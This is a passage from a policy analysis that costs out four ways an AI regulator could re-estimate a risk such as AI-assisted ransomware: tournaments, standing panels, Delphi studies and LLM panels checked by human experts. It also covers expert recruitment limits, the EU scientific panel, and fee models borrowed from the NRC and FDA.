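**Updated estimate = human estimate × (new LLM estimate ÷ old LLM estimate)**

Suppose that human experts put a risk at 2% and an LLM panel, given the same briefing, puts it at 1%. If the LLM panel's estimate rises to 1.5% after the next release, the regulator can raise the human estimate by the same proportion, to 3%. This corrects for the LLM panel's low estimates, provided that they remain too low by the same factor and the regulator uses the same version of the forecasting model both times.

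In SaferAI's results, the gap between simulated and human experts widened as the AI's capability rose, so each update made with simulated experts could capture only part of the increase. If five successive updates each came out 20% too low and the errors compounded, the last estimate would be 67% too low (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The regulator would therefore need to bring the experts back at fixed intervals, and sooner if the LLM estimate doubled or if estimates from different companies' models differed by more than an agreed factor. The experts wouldn't have to repeat every estimate. The LLM panels' probabilities were close to people's, so the experts could concentrate on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. If four of ten factors were such quantities, each expert would make 20 estimates per round instead of 50, which would take about one day instead of two and a half.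 The organiser should also include a few randomly chosen probabilities and have the experts estimate them before seeing the models' figures.

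## A worked budget for four panel designs

Suppose a regulator has to re-estimate one risk, such as AI-assisted ransomware, for ten new models in a year. It could run a tournament like XPT for each model, question the same sixty people every time, or recruit ten new experts each time for a Delphi study. It could also rely on an LLM panel and have human experts check it. The cost of each design depends partly on panelists' hourly rates, and advertised rates differ by a factor of twenty.

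### What an hour costs

RAND pays its forecasters the least. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* offers $200 a month for eight to ten hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour, which is less than half of what LEAP pays its superforecasters. RAND's forecasters may accept the lower rate because they also get a credential for their CVs and a chance to inform US policy.

Commercial recruiters advertise much higher rates. Handshake's job advert *Superforecaster* offers $140 to $245 an hour, and another Handshake advert, for forecasters with economic expertise, offers $105 to $140. Mercor's *Internal Human Super-Forecasters* offers $200 to $400 an hour for work at an unnamed leading AI laboratory. The recruiters may have paid less than they advertised. For specialist consultants, the best available figure is "several hundred dollars" an hour, which Lorenz and Fritz mention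 without a source. The budget below uses $300 an hour for everyone, so that the designs differ only in the hours they need.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the full hourly rate for the agency's technical staff at $337, which covers salaries, benefits, support staff and overheads. Salaries and benefits alone come to $154 an hour for staff who work directly on reactor safety. The average employee spends 1,481 hours a year on this direct work, so one full-time post costs about $499,000 at the full rate. The NRC generally bills for outside contractors separately, and an AI regulator would likewise have to add its panelists' fees to its staff costs.

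### The inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 10 | Assumed |
| Pay for panelists and checkers | $300 an hour | Assumed, within advertised rates |
| Regulator's staff | $337 an hour | Sourced: NRC |
| Tournament | 169 people, 36 hours each | Sourced: XPT's minimum |
| Tournament staff | 3,000 hours per release | Assumed |
| Standing panel | 60 people, 5 hours each per release | Assumed |
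| Standing panel staff | 600 hours to recruit, then 150 per release | Assumed |
| Delphi panel | 10 experts | Sourced: upper end of usual guidance |
| Delphi hours | 30 per expert | Assumed |
| Delphi staff | 300 hours per release | Assumed |
| Price of one LLM panel run | $75.59 | Sourced: Lorenz and Fritz, dearer model |
| LLM panel runs | 3 per release | Assumed |
| Expert check of the LLM answers | 8 hours per release | Assumed |
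| Human panels behind the LLM panel | one full Delphi and one 120-hour update a year | Assumed |
| LLM panel staff | 40 hours per release, 300 for the Delphi, 100 for the update | Assumed |
| Delphi turnaround | 4 months, or 17 weeks | Sourced: rule of thumb |
| Other turnaround times | see below | Assumed, except 12 weeks of XPT forecasting |

In this budget, recruiting one panelist takes ten staff hours, including checks for conflicts of interest and a contract. Writing the questions, cleaning the answers and reporting the results take 150 hours for each release, and a Delphi needs another 50 for its workshop and feedback. A tournament needs 1,690 hours for recruitment, 330 to read the participants' discussion once, and 980 for everything else.

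The tournament's schedule allows eight weeks for recruitment, 12 for forecasting and four for the report. A standing panel gets two weeks for two short rounds and one for the report. An LLM panel answers within the day, which leaves the rest of the week for the expert's check and the write-up.

### The four budgets

**Annual cost = (panelist hours × $300) + (staff hours × $337) + AI fees**

| Design | Person-hours | Fees | Staff cost | Total | Turnaround |
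|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament each time | 10 × 169 × 36 = 60,840 | $18,252,000 | 30,000 × $337 = $10,110,000 | $28,362,000 | 24 weeks |
| Standing panel | 10 × 60 × 5 = 3,000 | $900,000 | 2,100 × $337 = $707,700 | $1,607,700 | 3 weeks |
| New Delphi each time | 10 × 10 × 30 = 3,000 | $900,000 | 3,000 × $337 = $1,011,000 | $1,911,000 | 17 weeks |
| LLM panel with human checks | 300 + 120 + 80 = 500 | $152,268 | 800 × $337 = $269,600 | $421,868 | 1 week |

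The tournament is the most expensive design at any plausible rate of pay. If all 169 people accepted XPT's minimum fee of $2,000, the fees would fall to $3.38 million and the total to $13.5 million, still seven times the cost of the Delphi studies.

The standing panel and the Delphi studies need the same number of person-hours, but the standing panel divides them among more people. At twenty questions a day, a Delphi expert with 30 hours can answer about 37 questions in each of two rounds, which is fewer than the 50 in SaferAI's ransomware questionnaire. A standing panelist with five hours can answer only about six per round. The organiser could still cover all 37 questions by splitting the sixty panelists into six groups of ten and giving each group a different part of the attack. But the panel would then need ten specialists for every part, and all sixty would have to read about the new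 model. If that took an hour each, it would use a fifth of their time.

Nearly all the money in the LLM design goes to the people who set up the panel and check it. The AI fees come to $2,268 for the whole year, so a tenfold price increase would add only about $20,000. The one-week turnaround applies to the updates, but the full Delphi behind them takes four months, and the regulator would need to finish it before the first release.

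Each of the four totals covers only one risk. A regulator that also wanted estimates for biological weapons and loss of control would need roughly three times the money and three times as many specialists.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the annual total, in millions of dollars, when one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Tournament | Standing panel | Delphi | LLM panel |
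|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.36 | 1.61 | 1.91 | 0.42 |
| Pay of $25 an hour | 11.63 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| Pay of $400 an hour | 34.45 | 1.91 | 2.21 | 0.47 |
| Twice the hours per panelist | 46.61 | 2.51 | 2.81 | 0.57 |
| 5 releases | 14.18 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 20 releases | 56.72 | 3.01 | 3.82 | 0.58 |

Pay affects the total cost less than the wide range of advertised rates suggests. Raising pay from $25 to $400 an hour makes the standing panel about two and a half times as expensive, because the regulator pays its own staff either way. None of these changes alters the ranking of the four designs.

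The hours per panelist can change the cost ranking. A standing panel of sixty is cheap only if each member answers only a few questions. If all sixty answered SaferAI's whole questionnaire in both rounds, each would need about 40 hours per release. The panel would then cost $7.9 million a year, while ten-person Delphi studies with the same questionnaire would cost $2.2 million.

With four releases a year, the standing panel and the Delphi studies cost the same in the first year. The standing panel takes 600 staff hours to recruit but saves 150 on every release, so it becomes cheaper from the fifth release. At LEAP's retention rate, the regulator would have to replace at most about 25 of the sixty members after a year, which would take 250 staff hours. It might also have to pay members to stay available in quiet months. A retainer of $200 a month per member, the sum RAND pays for actual forecasting,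 would add $144,000 a year.

The largest saving comes from not calling a full panel for every release. Suppose the regulator screens each new model with three LLM panel runs, eight hours of an expert's time and 40 staff hours. The screening costs $16,107 per release, and a full Delphi costs $191,100, so:

**Annual cost = (10 × $16,107) + (number of full panels × $191,100)**

| Releases that trigger a full panel | Annual cost | Invitations needed |
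|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $352,000 | 48 |
| 3 of 10 | $734,000 | 143 |
| 5 of 10 | $1,117,000 | 239 |
| 10 of 10 | $2,072,000 | 478 |

The invitation figures are based on ten-person panels and SaferAI's acceptance rate of 21%. Screening saves money unless all ten releases trigger a panel, but it may miss a model that deserved a full panel. Lowering the threshold so that five releases qualify instead of three would cost $382,000 a year, which the regulator can weigh against the harm a missed model might do.

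### Running out of experts before money

Even with panels of nine, SaferAI's size, ten separate panels a year would take about 430 invitations (90 × 43 ÷ 9). That assumes every invited expert is eligible. If a third had disqualifying ties to AI companies, and a quarter of the rest refused the confidentiality terms or failed a security check, the organiser would need a list of about 860 candidates. Both fractions are guesses, but neither seems extreme for experts in both AI and cyberattacks.

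LEAP's experience suggests that recruitment is a bigger problem. At its 7% acceptance rate, recruiting a hundred Delphi panelists would take 1,430 invitations, more than a third of LEAP's list even with the economists included. If the regulator invited each person only once, it would use up the list in under three years.

Ten four-month studies a year would also overlap, with three or four running at any time and more than thirty experts working on them. Ten tournaments would need 1,690 participants, or the same 169 people for 360 hours each, which is nine full working weeks.

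Higher pay would make recruitment easier, but it wouldn't create any new experts in the short run. If doubling pay to $600 an hour raised the acceptance rate from 21% to 30%, the regulator would need 333 invitations instead of 478 to fill its ten-person panels. This would cost an extra $900,000, which the regulator could probably afford, judging by the fees that other regulators charge.

AI companies can also outbid a regulator for forecasters. The laboratory that Mercor recruits for wants each forecaster to work 20 to 30 hours a week, while the standing panel in this budget offers 50 hours a year. A forecaster who takes the laboratory's job may be unable to assess its models, or its competitors' models, for years.

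The European Union has already recruited a panel the size of the one in this budget, and it took fifty weeks. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, and the Commission announced the sixty members on 1 June 2026, 37 weeks after the deadline. The Commission had to balance nationalities and genders, so a regulator without those rules might be faster.

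Requiring independence narrows the pool of eligible panel members. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excludes anyone who works for, or has a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, which is much stricter than excluding only the staff of the developer under review. Applicants must also declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years. A past tie doesn't automatically disqualify them, but the Commission publishes members' declarations, so a developer could cite a past tie to attack an estimate. Members must keep professional secrets and follow the rules on classified information.

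The panel pays members only when it appoints them as rapporteur or contributor for a task the AI Office has requested. Other members can claim travel expenses, but the call offers no pay for attending meetings or commenting on drafts. Some experts will accept this for the influence and prestige, but it would be a weak basis for asking sixty people to make numerical estimates ten times a year.

The same few specialists tend to appear throughout this field. The European Commission's published membership list includes Mario Fritz, apparently the researcher who helped write both SaferAI's ransomware study and the study of LLM panels. His experience would be valuable on a forecasting panel, but if a regulator relied on him for the method, the human estimates and the check on the AI, all three would depend on one person's judgement.

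Any regulator could cheaply copy the EU panel's reserve list. Qualified applicants whom the Commission didn't appoint stay on the list for the panel's two-year term, so the Commission can replace a member without advertising again. The panel can also respond to events. In October 2026, four months after the appointments, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. A regulator that had to assemble a new panel for each question would still have been recruiting members.

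### Who could pay

Nuclear and drug regulators in the United States charge the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget this way, apart from certain exempt activities. It bills by the hour for licensing and inspection and charges an annual fee for each operating reactor, which is $5,554,000 in fiscal year 2026. The fee for one reactor would pay for the standing panel for more than three years.

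The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for a new drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027, and half that for one without. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, with some exceptions. One full application fee would cover the standing panel's ten re-estimations almost three times over. Even a tournament for one model, at $2.8 million, would cost less than the fee.

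The NRC and the FDA both raise most of their fee income from annual fees. The NRC expects $188 million from hourly and other service fees this year and $631 million from annual fees. According to the Federal Register, the FDA gets 20% from application fees and 80% from annual product fees. Annual fees suit a standing panel because the regulator has to recruit and retain its members even if nobody releases a model for three months.

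Suppose five developers share the cost of the standing panel under a fee structure like the FDA's. Each would pay $257,232 a year plus $32,154 per release, so a developer with three releases would pay $353,694 and a developer with one would pay $289,386. If the regulator charged only by the release, at $160,770 each, the developer with three releases would pay $482,310 and the developer with one would pay $160,770. Charging only by the release puts the cost on the companies that cause the work, but it also gives them a reason to present a new model as a minor update. The FDA charges no application fee for supplements to existing applications, so its annual fees have to help pay for reviewing them.

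A regulator should collect the developer's payment before the panel answers. FDA application fees are due on submission, so a company that expects a refusal can't withhold payment. A company that withdraws before the agency accepts the application for review gets 75% back. An AI regulator could offer a similar refund to a developer that cancels a release. However much the developer pays, it should have no say in choosing the panelists.

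Hourly billing exposes a developer to an open-ended cost if the panel disagrees and asks for more evidence. In August 2026, the NRC set fixed caps on service fees for requested work that leads to a final safety evaluation, partly to make costs predictable. Under a cap, someone else has to pay for any overrun. The NRC recovers most of what service fees don't cover through annual fees, so other companies could pay for one difficult case.

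Small developers may need lower fees. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application, and US law gives advanced reactor applicants a reduced NRC rate of $154 an hour. At that rate, the 300 staff hours for one Delphi study would cost $46,200 instead of $101,100. The panelists would still cost $90,000, so the reduced rate would not help a small company much unless the regulator or the taxpayer also covered part of their pay.

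*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the law. According to an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, large developers will fund the office, each paying a proportional share of an assessment. The office would therefore have income to draw on if it decided to commission a forecasting panel.

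The fees would be small compared with the cost of developing a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A re-estimation by the standing panel would add less than 0.2% to that cost, and a tournament less than 3%. Training a leading model probably costs far more now, so these percentages would be smaller.

Waiting for the answer could cost a developer much more than the fee. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion in its first year, or about $2.7 million a day. If the release had to wait for the panel, a three-week wait would postpone $58 million of revenue and a 17-week wait would postpone $326 million. The real loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the previous model, and a panel that worked alongside the developer's own safety tests might cause no delay. But on these figures, a developer would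 gain by paying double the standing panel's fee to get the answer one day sooner.
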